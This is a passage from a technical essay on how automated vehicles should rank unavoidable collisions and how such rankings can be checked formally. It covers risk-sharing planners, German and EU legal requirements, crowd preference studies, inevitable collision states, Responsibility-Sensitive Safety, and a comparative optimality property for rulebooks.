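| Pedestrians before vehicles | Swerve | Swerve |

Both strict orders have this problem because they split harm to people across several rules. An engineer can avoid it by scoring harm to all people on one scale and giving pedestrians a steeper injury curve than belted occupants. Pedestrians then get more protection at the same impact speed, but light contact with one no longer outweighs two likely deaths.

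### Sharing out risk between road users

All of the scores so far assume that the car knows what each manoeuvre will lead to. In practice it has to guess where everyone will be a second later. Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner around this uncertainty. It generates many possible paths and calculates, for each path and each road user,

risk = *p* × *H*,

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm that the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where the others will go. Its output is a cloud of possible positions around the most likely one.

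To estimate harm, the planner first works out how much the collision would change a person's velocity. For road users A and B with masses *m*A and *m*B, the change for A is

Δ*v*A = *m*B / (*m*A + *m*B) × closing speed.

The same formula gives the velocity changes for the pedestrian and the oncoming car in the table above, and explains why a 75 kg pedestrian takes nearly the whole impact and a 1,500 kg car almost none. The planner then converts Δ*v* into harm using curves fitted to American crash records, which estimate the probability of a serious injury. There is one curve for protected road users, such as people in cars, and another for unprotected ones. The model also accounts for where the vehicle is struck, but leaves out property damage and all personal characteristics, such as age and gender.

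A ceiling on risk comes next. A path is invalid if its risk exceeds a maximum acceptable value, and the planner may use an invalid path only if no valid one exists. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. Unlike a sum of everyone's risk, a ceiling stops the car from concentrating danger on one person to lower that sum slightly.

Among the valid paths, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress and picks the cheapest. If no path is valid, it drops comfort and progress and considers risk alone. This step works like a strict priority. The risk cost itself is a weighted sum of four principles:

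- The Bayes principle lowers the average risk of everyone in the scene.
- The equality principle lowers the differences in risk between people.
- The maximin principle lowers the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle subtracts part of the risk of people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

The last of these is a milder form of fault first. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the reduction below 100%, because the car would otherwise give no weight to the responsible person's risk.

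These principles can conflict. Suppose path P gives a cyclist a 1% chance of a collision with harm 0.9 and endangers nobody else. Path Q gives the cyclist and a driver each a 10% chance of a collision with harm 0.2.

| Principle | Cost of P | Cost of Q | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes (average risk) | 0.0045 | 0.02 | P |
| Equality (difference in risk) | 0.009 | 0 | Q |
| Maximin (worst harm) | 0.9 | 0.2 | Q |

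With equal weights, the total is about 0.91 for P and 0.22 for Q, so the planner chooses Q. The maximin cost almost entirely determines this choice because it ignores probability. Geisslinger and colleagues anticipated this and raise the worst harm to a power γ, which shrinks it, but in this example γ would have to reach about 48 before the planner chose P. Which distribution counts as "fair" therefore depends on the weights and γ as much as on the four principles. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the risk ceiling open and think society should settle them.

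The experiment compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under both planners, but the risk to others was clearly lower under the non-selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The results for simulated accidents were less clear, because there were few of them and the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners. The experiment left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, so nobody has yet shown in this setting what the fault discount does.

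*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a published criticism that some of the four principles can directly oppose each other. The researchers add their own objection, that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver who has the car in her blind spot is less certain about what it will do, so she faces a risk that the car's estimate may leave out. They simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that averages the car's own risk and the risk as others would see it. Compared with a planner that used only the car's view, this one increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that used only the others' view did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. The percentages depend on how uncertain the other road users were about the car,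 which the researchers set by hand.

Risk is a good target for planning, but a rule about risk is hard to check. A rollout records only what happened, without the probability of other outcomes. If the car passes a cyclist at 30 cm and nobody gets hurt, the recorded harm is zero. Checking a rule about risk therefore also requires a prediction model, which the safety case has to justify.

### What the law has already settled

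In some places, the law limits which of these orders manufacturers can choose. In 2021 Germany added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act, which sets technical requirements for driverless cars in approved operating areas. As enacted, it requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car must harm one legally protected interest or another, the system must take account of their importance, with human life first. If the car must endanger one human life or another, the system must not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

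The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 includes the same ban on weighing personal characteristics in its technical requirements. As adopted in 2022, it also says that the system must not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it, and that its strategy should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

Germany has revised its Act since 2021, and the federal justice ministry's current copy has a different heading for section 1a, on automated driving. The EU regulation also has a newer consolidated version. A safety case should therefore quote the wording in force on the day of approval.

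Translated into a rulebook, these requirements settle a good deal:

| Requirement | What it implies | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce harm as well as prevent it (Germany) | A graded score for harm | A collision score of only yes or no |
| Human life first (Germany) | Danger to life ranks above damage to property | Risking a pedestrian's life to spare a van |
| No weighting by personal characteristics (Germany and EU) | The same score whoever the person is | Scores that depend on age or gender |
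| People outside not below people inside (EU) | One rule for everybody, or people outside first | Occupants first |
| Account for vulnerability (EU) | Separate injury curves or rules for unprotected people | Treating a pedestrian like a belted driver |

The German text is hard to reconcile with a pure fault-first order. If the at-fault rule covers property damage and ranks at the top, a car could endanger someone's life to avoid damaging a van. Fault can still count lower in the order, for example to decide between two collisions that would harm people about equally. Neither law mentions fault in this context, and a person's conduct is probably not a "personal characteristic", but a court might have to decide that.

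One order that seems to fit both laws puts harm to people first, using a single scale of injury bands for everyone, followed by fault, property damage and traffic rules such as the double line. Under this order, the car in the pedestrian example would very likely brake rather than crash head-on, and it would scrape the van to spare the pedestrian. Other orders also fit, because neither law specifies, for example, how to compare a serious injury to one person with moderate injuries to three.

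A reader can easily check the ban on personal characteristics from the rulebook's scoring formulas. If two outcomes *x* and *x*′ differ only in who the people are, then *r*(*x*) = *r*(*x*′) must hold for every rule *r*. The ban makes the score less accurate, since it has to ignore that older people suffer worse injuries in the same impact.

The same ban is much harder to check in a neural network that sees camera images, because age and gender are often visible in them. A tester can swap one simulated pedestrian for another, keep everything else the same and see whether the car's path changes. But a car that slows down earlier for a child may be doing so because children are more likely to run, not because the policy ranks a child's life higher. The comparison is easiest to interpret late in an emergency, when neither pedestrian could move far enough to affect the outcome.

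### What people prefer

Human preferences offer some evidence about the questions the law leaves open. Helou and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Motional, simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed pairs of these drives to 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and asked which drive was more reasonable. The researchers pooled the 40,560 answers to identify one preferred drive in each of the 1,682 pairs.

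Experts wrote a 14-rule rulebook without access to the crowd's answers. It left 118 pairs unranked and matched the crowd on 78.9% of the others. Chang and colleagues also designed ScenicRules' hierarchical rulebook independently of these answers, and it matched on 80.9%. Helou and colleagues trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on the answers, and it reached 82.3%.

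The median annotator agreed with the pooled preference 84.1% of the time. Chang and colleagues use this figure to argue that much of their rulebook's mismatch reflects disagreement among people. That is partly fair, but 84% isn't an upper limit for a model. Pooling cancels out individual errors, so a good model could match the pooled preference more often than most annotators do. Helou and colleagues also looked separately at pairs on which more than 90% of annotators agreed. The random forest matched the annotators on 93.3% of these pairs. The experts' rulebook, with a small decision tree to rank the pairs it left open, matched them on 86.8%, so it went against a near-consensus on about one pair in eight.

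In one such case, the first drive strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the second passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. All 14 annotators preferred the first. Under the rulebook, the second ranked better because staying on the correct side of the road had higher priority than keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

The evidence about collisions is weaker, because only about 14% of the pairs contain one and the videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit anything. The most useful pair compares hitting a pedestrian with hitting a vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred hitting the vehicle. The experts' rulebook produced the same ranking. The random forest did not, although it was more accurate overall, and neither did logistic regression, a simpler trained model. A model can therefore match preferences well on average and still get the top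 of the order wrong, which is one reason to write that part by hand instead of learning it from preferences.

People also seem to care about who caused a problem. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ScenicRules rulebook ranks an evasive move, such as a lane change, higher because it keeps more distance from them, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians having caused the lack of space themselves, and suggest that rules should distinguish between violations the car starts and violations others start. But the annotators gave no reasons, and may have just disliked the abrupt manoeuvre. Nobody was about to get hurt, so the scene supports considering fault when scoring clearance but provides very little evidence about whom to hit.

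Chang and colleagues then kept the safety-critical group at the top but let the order of the lower groups vary between scenarios, which raised the match with the annotators' answers to about 86%. An algorithm chose each order to fit those answers, so part of the gain may not carry over to new scenarios. The result still suggests that people have no single order for the lower rules, and that a specification can reasonably keep its top level fixed.

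The dataset covers sunny weather on two simple maps, without cyclists or traffic lights. It is better suited to finding badly written rules than to settling which collision is worse.

### Are these cases too rare to guide design?

Some critics think this debate gets far more attention than it deserves. Drivers almost never face a clear choice between two victims, and in an emergency they rarely know how each option would turn out. On this view, a manufacturer would save more lives by improving the car's sensors and making it brake earlier than by ranking collisions that may never occur.

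The point about priorities in engineering is sound. Braking a quarter of a second sooner would prevent the collision at 17 m, and the car would then need no ranking. But a choice that is rare for one driver can come up regularly across a fleet. If one trip in 100 million ended in such a choice, a fleet making 10 million trips a day would face one about every ten days, and cars with the same software would tend to choose the same way. That seems enough to justify a written order and some targeted tests, though not most of a safety team's time.

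Uncertainty about outcomes is a reason to rank risks instead, as Geisslinger and colleagues do. They cite a European Commission expert group that treats dilemmas as a limiting case of ordinary risk management. The weights a car would use to choose between two collisions also determine how much room it leaves a cyclist in everyday overtaking.

People also disagree about who should decide. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by the ethicist Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair, who insist that "we the people have to decide who to save". In their view, leaving the choice to engineers because it seldom comes up would deny the public a decision that belongs to it.

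A priority order can matter even when nobody gets hurt. Chang and colleagues describe a case in Austin in which a scooter rider suddenly fell from the bike lane onto the road in front of a Waymo car. The car avoided the rider by swerving into the next lane, and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. A priority order that ranked staying in the lane above avoiding the rider would not have justified the swerve.

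## Finding the situations in which a collision is unavoidable

The Waymo car in Austin had a way past the fallen rider. If it had hit the rider, a checker would have needed to know that the collision was avoidable. An avoidable collision is a failure in itself, but if a collision was unavoidable, the checker has to determine whether a different one would have been less bad.

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) lists deciding whether a collision is unavoidable among four main difficulties in certifying automated vehicles, and points out that mistakes in either direction are harmful. If the car's software wrongly classifies a crash as unavoidable, the car may prepare for impact while it still has room to steer clear. If the software wrongly classifies a crash as avoidable, the car loses time in which it could have reduced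 the damage. A checker can make the same mistakes, either excusing a collision the policy could have avoided or faulting the policy for one it could not.

### Inevitable collision states

The roboticists Fraichard and Asama introduced the concept of an inevitable collision state in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A state here includes the car's position, speed and heading, and the analysis also takes account of how the obstacles move. Fraichard's *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (2014) gives the formal definition. A state *s* is an inevitable collision state if and only if

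∀ *π*, ∃ *t* ∈ [0, ∞] such that *π*(*s*, *t*) is in collision,

where *π* is a trajectory that the car could follow and *π*(*s*, *t*) is the state it reaches at time *t* after starting from *s*. In words, every trajectory open to the car hits something sooner or later. The car need not be touching anything yet. Fraichard's example is a car travelling very fast a few metres from a wall. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a robotics textbook, adds that the set of such states grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does.

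The definition covers all obstacles together, and Fraichard shows that checking them one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a pedestrian is 17 m ahead and an oncoming car occupies the next lane. The car could avoid the pedestrian alone by swerving, or the oncoming car alone by staying in its lane, but with both present it can't avoid a collision.

### The boundaries in the pedestrian example

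With the next lane empty again, the car has three manoeuvres worth considering. If it brakes in its lane from speed *v* with delay *δ* and deceleration *a*, it needs

*vδ* + *v*² / 2*a* = 4.5 + 14.1 ≈ 18.6 m.

If the car swerves at constant speed, it needs the 15.8 m calculated earlier. It can also brake while steering, but both draw on the same tyre grip. Engineers usually describe this limit with a friction circle, in which the combined acceleration √(*a*x² + *a*y²) cannot exceed 8 m/s². Steering at 7 m/s² therefore leaves √(64 − 49) ≈ 3.9 m/s² for braking. Over the 0.76 s swerve, this braking shortens the distance travelled by about 1.1 m, to 14.7 m. No other combination of braking and steering needs less distance in this simple model.

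Below 14.7 m, every manoeuvre ends in a collision. At 14.5 m, full braking still leaves an impact speed of about 8 m/s.

These boundaries move a good deal when the conditions change:

| Manoeuvre | Dry road, 0.3 s delay | Dry road, 0.5 s delay | Half the grip, 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 18.6 m | 21.6 m | 32.6 m |
| Swerve at constant speed | 15.8 m | 18.8 m | 20.5 m |
| Brake and swerve | 14.7 m | 17.7 m | 19.4 m |

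Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 m to every boundary. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance but lengthens the swerve by only about 40%, so the stretch of road in which the car has to cross the double line to spare the pedestrian grows from about 4 m to about 13 m. A priority order that puts people above lane markings therefore matters most in the rain.

A clearance margin also moves the boundary. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates the sideways separation a car needs as half the combined width of the car and the obstacle, plus a safety margin. If 0.5 m of the 2 m in the example were margin, the car could avoid contact from about 13.5 m away. To determine whether a collision was unavoidable, a checker should leave out the margin and score close passes under a separate rule.

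### Which manoeuvres should count

The answer depends heavily on which manoeuvres the checker allows. If it excludes crossing the double line because that is illegal, the boundary rises from 14.7 m to 18.6 m. When a policy stays in its lane at 17 m and hits the pedestrian, the collision then appears unavoidable, even though the car could have avoided it by crossing the line, as the priority order favours. The checker should therefore include every manoeuvre the car can physically perform, and the violation scores should penalise those it shouldn't perform.

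Published tests often consider a narrower set of maneuvers. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts hazards into the path of learned driving models, treats a case as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path prevents an at-fault collision with the inserted object within 4 s. At the shortest look-ahead time, 0.5 s, 22% of the samples in one of its datasets and 28% in the other met this definition, and none did at longer times. Leaving these samples out changed the measured effects by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the narrow definition matters little for that benchmark. It would matter more in a check of priorities, because steering might avoid some of those collisions.

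*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a system that generates crash scenarios, uses a different test. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in a window before the impact, the car had at least 5 m of space to the side, or more space ahead than *v*² / (2*a*) + 1.5 m, with *a* = 6.5 m/s². At 15 m/s the second condition requires about 18.8 m, close to the braking distance in the example. The sideways condition is much cruder because it ignores the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. If the car had 5 m of empty road beside it, a collision with a pedestrian 3 m ahead would count as avoidable at any speed.

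It is harder to decide how skilled the imaginary driver should be. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 1,880 emergencies in which a truck blocks the road at a T-junction, with varying speeds, warning times and road friction. Their evasive strategies avoided the collision in 81% of cases and reduced the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for braking alone. The strategies include controlled drifting of the kind a professional driver might use. A checker that counts drifting as available will find more ways to avoid a collision, but it will also hold an ordinary car to the standard of a stunt driver. It seems fairer to include only manoeuvres that the manufacturer has shown this type of car can perform, and to name them in the safety case.

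### Computing the answer in traffic

For one pedestrian standing still, a few lines of arithmetic can show whether a collision is unavoidable. With several moving vehicles, the checker has infinitely many trajectories to consider. A common shortcut is to try only a few, such as full braking and hard steering to each side. Söntges and Althoff, in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this shortcut can find an escape but can't prove that none exists. With the pedestrian at 15 m, full braking fails and so does swerving at constant speed, but braking and swerving together works. A checker that tried only the first two would wrongly excuse a policy that hit the pedestrian.

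Söntges and Althoff instead calculate the reachable set, which contains every position and velocity the car could have at a given time without having hit anything. Their program covers this set with boxes, each representing a range of positions and velocities. At each 0.15 s time step, the program expands each box by as much as the car's acceleration allows and cuts away the parts that obstacles occupy. When there are too many boxes, it merges some. The boxes always include every position and velocity the real car could reach, and possibly others, so no escape exists if no boxes remain. If some remain, there may or may not be an escape.

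They tried the method on a simulated two-lane road, where the car ahead brakes suddenly and another approaches in the opposite lane. The program calculated 3 s ahead from three successive moments. It found that either overtaking or braking might work at the first, only braking might work at the second, and nothing would work at the third. The car therefore had to brake by the second moment to have any chance of avoiding a collision. The calculation took several seconds in their unoptimised code, which is too slow for a moving car but fast enough for checking a recording.

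To run faster, the method treats braking and steering as independent, so the imaginary car can do both at full strength at the same time. In the pedestrian example, this would put the boundary at about 13.6 m instead of 14.7 m. Between these distances the collision is unavoidable, but the method can't prove it because some boxes remain in the reachable set. A checker should therefore classify a collision as avoidable if it has found an actual escape trajectory, unavoidable if the reachable set is empty, and undecided otherwise. Tighter boxes can shrink the undecided region but take more computing time.

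Other researchers work backwards from the obstacles. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (2014), Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues enlarge each obstacle to include the states from which the robot can no longer avoid it. They give an algorithm for scenes in which only the robot moves.

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, turned the question into an optimisation problem. Their program takes the other vehicles' movements from a recording and searches for any sequence of accelerations that keeps the car clear of all of them for the next 2 s, in steps of 0.1 s. The car's position (*p*, *q*), speed *v* and heading *φ* change according to

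*ṗ* = *v* cos *φ*, *q̇* = *v* sin *φ*, *v̇* = *a*x, *φ̇* = *a*y / *v*.

The program simplifies these equations by assuming that the heading and speed change little. It limits *a*x and *a*y to a friction circle, approximated by 12 straight lines, and caps braking at 8 m/s². Three circles of radius 1.3 m represent each vehicle's body, and two vehicles are clear of each other as long as no circle of one overlaps a circle of the other. Any escape is enough, so the program doesn't look for the best one. If the solver establishes that the constraints have no solution, the program counts the collision as unavoidable at that moment.

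This is probably the most practical starting point for checking recorded rollouts, but two details need changing. The basic version has no road edges, so driving along a crowded pavement could count as an escape if the recording contains only vehicles. Yan and colleagues note that such limits are easy to add. The 2 s horizon is also too short at high speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 56 m and 3.75 s to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so it will hit an obstacle that blocks the whole road 50 m ahead. The program still reports an escape, because the car has covered only 44 m after 2 s of full braking. The horizon should last at least until the car has stopped or safely passed the danger.

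### What the others might do

Yan and colleagues could use the other vehicles' real movements because the drives had already ended. A car on the road has to predict those movements, and the prediction can determine whether a collision counts as unavoidable. In the example, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s in the direction of the swerve raises the distance needed for swerving at constant speed from 15.8 m to 20.7 m, while one walking the other way lowers it to 11.8 m.

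Fraichard shows that if a car assumes the worst about other road users, every state becomes an inevitable collision state, even on an almost empty road. The region that another road user could occupy keeps growing over time until it covers the whole road, so every trajectory ends in a possible collision. A checker that used this assumption would excuse every collision as unavoidable. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) criticizes worst-case analysis for treating other drivers as if they were pursuing the car, which ordinary drivers don't do.

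Assigning each road user one predicted path avoids this problem, but any guarantee fails as soon as somebody departs from the prediction. Probabilities describe the uncertainty better, but they only let an engineer reduce the risk of a collision, not rule one out.

Yan and colleagues compared warning methods on 5,050 simulated motorway drives, 50 of which ended in a crash. A method that assumes one nearby vehicle will behave in the worst possible way detected the largest number of unavoidable collisions, but it also raised more false alarms, for instance when the car was overtaking. A method that assumes every vehicle will keep its speed and heading raised fewer false alarms but missed a crash in which another vehicle cut in sharply.

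Recorded movements remove the need for a prediction, but only if the other road users would have moved the same way whatever the car did. Yan and colleagues make this assumption for their 2 s horizon. Suppose a van was following closely and the car never braked in the recording. If the checker tests full braking, the recorded van keeps going and hits the car from behind, so braking appears to cause a collision. The van's driver would probably have braked too. For close interactions like this, the checker should repeat the calculation with a van that reacts to the car and report whether the answer changes.

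Because of sensing error, the car's measurements may not show whether a collision is avoidable. If the car measures the pedestrian's distance as 15.5 m with an error of up to 1 m, the true distance may lie on either side of the 14.7 m boundary. A simulator provides the true distance, so the checker can determine whether an escape existed. It must also determine whether the sensors could have revealed that escape. If so, the policy is at fault for missing it. Otherwise, the fault may lie with the sensors or with a speed that was too high for what the car could detect.

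### The duty to stay out of such states

The policy must not drive into a state from which a collision is unavoidable, and if it ends up in one anyway, it must limit the harm. A policy that fails the first requirement can still fully meet the second.

Suppose a rollout begins with the pedestrian 12 m ahead and the car travelling at 15 m/s. Full braking reduces the impact speed to about 10.2 m/s. The policy's serious mistake came before the rollout began, even if it brakes fully from that point and appears to have done as well as it could. The car could have stopped within those 12 m from about 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h. If the pedestrian had been in plain view since the car was 40 m away, the policy also had about 1.4 s in which it could have started to brake and still stopped in time, but it did not brake.

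A test of emergency behaviour should therefore include the seconds before the emergency. The checker can step backwards through the recording to the last moment at which an escape existed, then examine what the policy could sense and what it did. *Teach-to-Crash* does part of this by looking for sideways space at any moment in its time window. It classed as avoidable 39.8% of the collisions it provoked with the CARLA driving simulator's built-in autopilot, and 84.1% of those with TraverseV4, a learned controller. *Teach-to-Crash* presents the second figure as exploratory, and its crude test for space may inflate both. Even so, the figures show that it would be misleading to assume that a policy that crashed had no choice.

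If the pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van when the car was 12 m away, the case is harder. The policy could not have seen them, but it could have seen the van. To be able to stop within a visible distance *D*, the car must drive no faster than

*v* = −*aδ* + √((*aδ*)² + 2*aD*).

For *D* = 12 m this gives 11.7 m/s again. For *D* = 5 m it gives 6.9 m/s, or about 25 km/h. A car that slowed to 25 km/h beside every row of parked vehicles would be safer for pedestrians, but it would hold up traffic on many streets where careful people drive faster.

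A complete ban on entering states where a collision is unavoidable cannot be enforced. In *Motion Safety with People* (2015), Fraichard argues that nobody can guarantee that a robot moving among people will never collide with them. He had earlier proposed a weaker guarantee, which he calls passive motion safety, that if a collision must happen, the robot will be at rest when it does. The robot has to avoid only states in which every braking trajectory leads to a collision before the robot has stopped. Because braking ends after a few seconds, the robot can assume the worst about everyone else's movements without having to treat the whole road as occupied.

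A car that stops suddenly in a fast lane may meet the requirement of passive safety and still cause a crash. In 2009, Fraichard and three colleagues proposed a stronger version, in which the other party must also have had time to stop or avoid the collision. Fraichard also points out that if everyone on the road kept to passive safety, there would be no collisions.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

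Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model published by the driver-assistance company Mobileye in 2017, starts from a similar idea. It replaces the worst that others could physically do with the worst that they could reasonably do. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to aircraft, describes each rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". As long as the condition holds, the proper response keeps the vehicle safe. For one car behind another, the condition is a gap of at least

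*d* = *v*r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*r + *aρ*)² / 2*b*min − *v*f² / 2*b*max,

where *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and *ρ* is the response time of the rear car. During that time it may accelerate at up to *a*, and afterwards it brakes at *b*min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*max. RSS defines sideways distances in a similar way. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), two vehicles are in a dangerous situation only when they are too close in both directions, and the proper response then depends on how the danger arose.

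RSS can be used to assign blame for entering an unavoidable state. A car that keeps its distances and responds properly does not cause a collision, and if every car did the same, there should be no collisions. Yan and colleagues analysed a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a vehicle entered without giving way to one already going round. Their program used a purely physical test to identify the moment at which the vehicle already in the roundabout could no longer escape, and this test does not consider right of way. Under a responsibility-based model, the entering vehicle would presumably be at fault.

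The RSS formula also gives a warning before the car reaches the physical boundary. For the standing pedestrian (*v*f = 0), it requires a gap of about 24.9 m, assuming a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s². The car would have to start responding 6 m before its last chance to stop in the lane and 10 m before the collision became unavoidable. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating critical test scenarios, describes this caution as deliberate. The paper therefore derives a less cautious version of the formula, based on physical limits, to identify the situations that a car could still get out of.

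But the guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If the road allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 32.6 m to stop, so keeping the required 24.9 m would not save the pedestrian. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies of real driving in which values based on average human behaviour may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones, and concludes that no single set of values suits all conditions. A manufacturer could adjust the values to the weather, but would then also have to show in the safety case that the car recognises a slippery road in time.

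RSS also doesn't rank unavoidable collisions, which is where a priority order matters most. A policy could keep every RSS distance, be forced into a collision by somebody else's mistake, and then choose the worst one available. Mobileye's principles do include a duty to avoid a crash, but only when the car can do so without causing another. In the Ann Arbor crash, one of the warning methods gave the alarm 0.7 s before the collision became unavoidable. The vehicle with the right of way may have been blameless, but an order that puts human life first still requires a policy in its place to use that time.

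## Turning the order into a property that can be checked

In the pedestrian example, the car cannot avoid a collision once the pedestrian is less than 14.7 m ahead. Some policies will still hurt the pedestrian much less than others, so a checker needs a requirement that distinguishes them.

### Why "never collide" does not work

With the pedestrian 12 m ahead, every manoeuvre breaks the no-collision requirement, so breaking it is no evidence about the policy.

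Engineers could require the car to avoid a collision whenever it can. This works at 17 m, where the car can swerve. At 12 m the car can't avoid a collision, so every policy passes, including one that hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s.

A fixed limit on impact speed doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the limit is 11 m/s. At 12 m, full braking correctly passes, with an impact at about 10.2 m/s, and holding speed correctly fails. At 10 m, even full braking results in an impact at 11.7 m/s, so every policy fails again. At 14 m, full braking would reduce the impact speed to 8.5 m/s, but a policy that brakes late and hits the pedestrian at 10.9 m/s still passes. The requirement has to depend on what the car could have achieved in each situation.

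### The comparative property

The comparative property judges the policy's manoeuvre against the others that were open to the car. Let *S* be a set of situations, *M*(*s*) the manoeuvres open to the car in situation *s*, *f*(*s*) the manoeuvre that the policy performs there, and *x*(*s*, *m*) the outcome of manoeuvre *m*. The policy satisfies the property if

∀ *s* ∈ *S*, ∀ *m* ∈ *M*(*s*): *x*(*s*, *m*) is not strictly better than *x*(*s*, *f*(*s*)),

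where the rulebook determines which outcomes are strictly better. In other words, no situation in the set offers a manoeuvre that ranks strictly above the policy's own. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* calls a path optimal if no other path is strictly better, so the property requires an optimal path every time. If the policy chooses at random, the property has to hold for every path it could draw.

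The policy violates the property if

∃ *s* ∈ *S*, ∃ *m* ∈ *M*(*s*) such that *x*(*s*, *m*) is strictly better than *x*(*s*, *f*(*s*)).

A counterexample therefore consists of a situation and a better manoeuvre than the one the policy chose. For an ordinary safety property, the situation is enough, because the property already specifies which outputs are unsafe. Under a priority order, whether an output is right depends on the situation.

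The choice of *S* determines how much of the drive the property covers. The policy described earlier, which brakes only once a clearly visible pedestrian is 12 m away, passes if *S* contains only the situation at 12 m but fails if *S* also contains the one at 40 m. Including earlier situations therefore covers the duty to avoid reaching a point where a collision is unavoidable, without a separate rule.

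### The pedestrian at 12 metres

The car travels 4.5 m before its brakes take effect, which leaves 7.5 m. Full braking then reduces the square of its speed to

15² − 2 × 8 × 7.5 = 105.

If a policy brakes just as hard but starts later, the collision score depends on the time *t*, in seconds, at which the brakes take effect:

score = 33 + 240*t*.

| Manoeuvre | Brakes take effect | Impact speed | Collision score |
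|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully at once | After 0.3 s | 10.2 m/s | 105 |
| Brake fully but late | After 0.49 s | 12.2 m/s | 150 |
| Hold speed | Never | 15 m/s | 225 |

The late-braking policy violates the comparative property because the full-braking path has a lower collision score and does equally well on the line rule. The difference in collision score comes from a braking delay of less than 0.2 s.

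### Refuting is easier than proving

A checker can refute the late-braking policy by finding one better path, such as one that scores 130, and showing that the car could have driven it. The path doesn't have to be the best one available.

To prove that a policy satisfies the property, the checker has to show that no manoeuvre scores better than the one the policy chooses. There are infinitely many manoeuvres, so it can't test each one and instead needs a lower bound on the best achievable score. At 12 m, the car has 7.5 m left once its brakes respond and can't decelerate faster than 8 m/s², so no manoeuvre can take more than 120 off the square of its speed. Since no manoeuvre avoids the pedestrian, every combination of braking and steering scores at least 105. Full braking scores 105, so it is optimal.

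Real traffic rarely allows such a short argument. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, by Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn of Iowa State University, describes a search that calculates bounds by computer. Its purpose is to choose a good policy, but a checker could use the same bounds to judge an existing one. The method describes each candidate by a few numbers and covers all the candidates with boxes. It then scores the candidate at the centre of each box. If the score can't change faster than a known rate *L* as those numbers change, every candidate in the box scores at least

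score at the centre − *L* × distance from the centre to the farthest corner.

If this lower bound is above the best score found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it can cut the box in half and repeat.

For the pedestrian at 12 m, each candidate is a time between 0.3 s and 0.8 s at which full braking takes effect. The true rate of change is 240 per second, but suppose the checker has only an upper bound of 300 per second.

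| Step | Best score found | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 165 | 90 | 75 |
| After one split | 135 | 97.5 | 37.5 |
| After two splits | 120 | 101.25 | 18.75 |

After one split, the search has found a path that scores 135, which shows that the policy scoring 150 is not the best. It can also discard the half with the later braking times, because nothing in it scores below 157.5. After two splits, the search has proved that a policy scoring 105 is within 3.75 points of the best in this family. More splits reduce the uncertainty further, but never to zero in this example.

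Wongpiromsarn proves that the bounds are valid whenever the computation stops, so a checker can report the gap it has reached. For a rulebook with several rules, the search starts with the most important one, keeps the candidates that might still be best, and bounds the next rule's score among those.

This method is hard to use for emergencies for two reasons. First, the table covers only full braking in the lane. Partial braking and steering add numbers to the description of each candidate, and the number of boxes grows quickly with each added number. Second, the method needs a known limit on how fast the score changes, but collision scores can jump. At 17 m, a swerve that just misses the pedestrian scores 0, while almost the same swerve scores about 225 if the corner of the car hits them, and no finite *L* covers that jump. A checker could treat paths that hit and paths that miss separately,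 or average the score over small errors in the pedestrian's position, which can smooth out the jump.

### How much worse is too much worse

The strict property is too demanding in practice, so a usable test needs a tolerance. A policy that brakes 0.01 s later than the earliest moment physically possible scores 107.4 at 12 m and fails, although nobody could measure the difference in injury.

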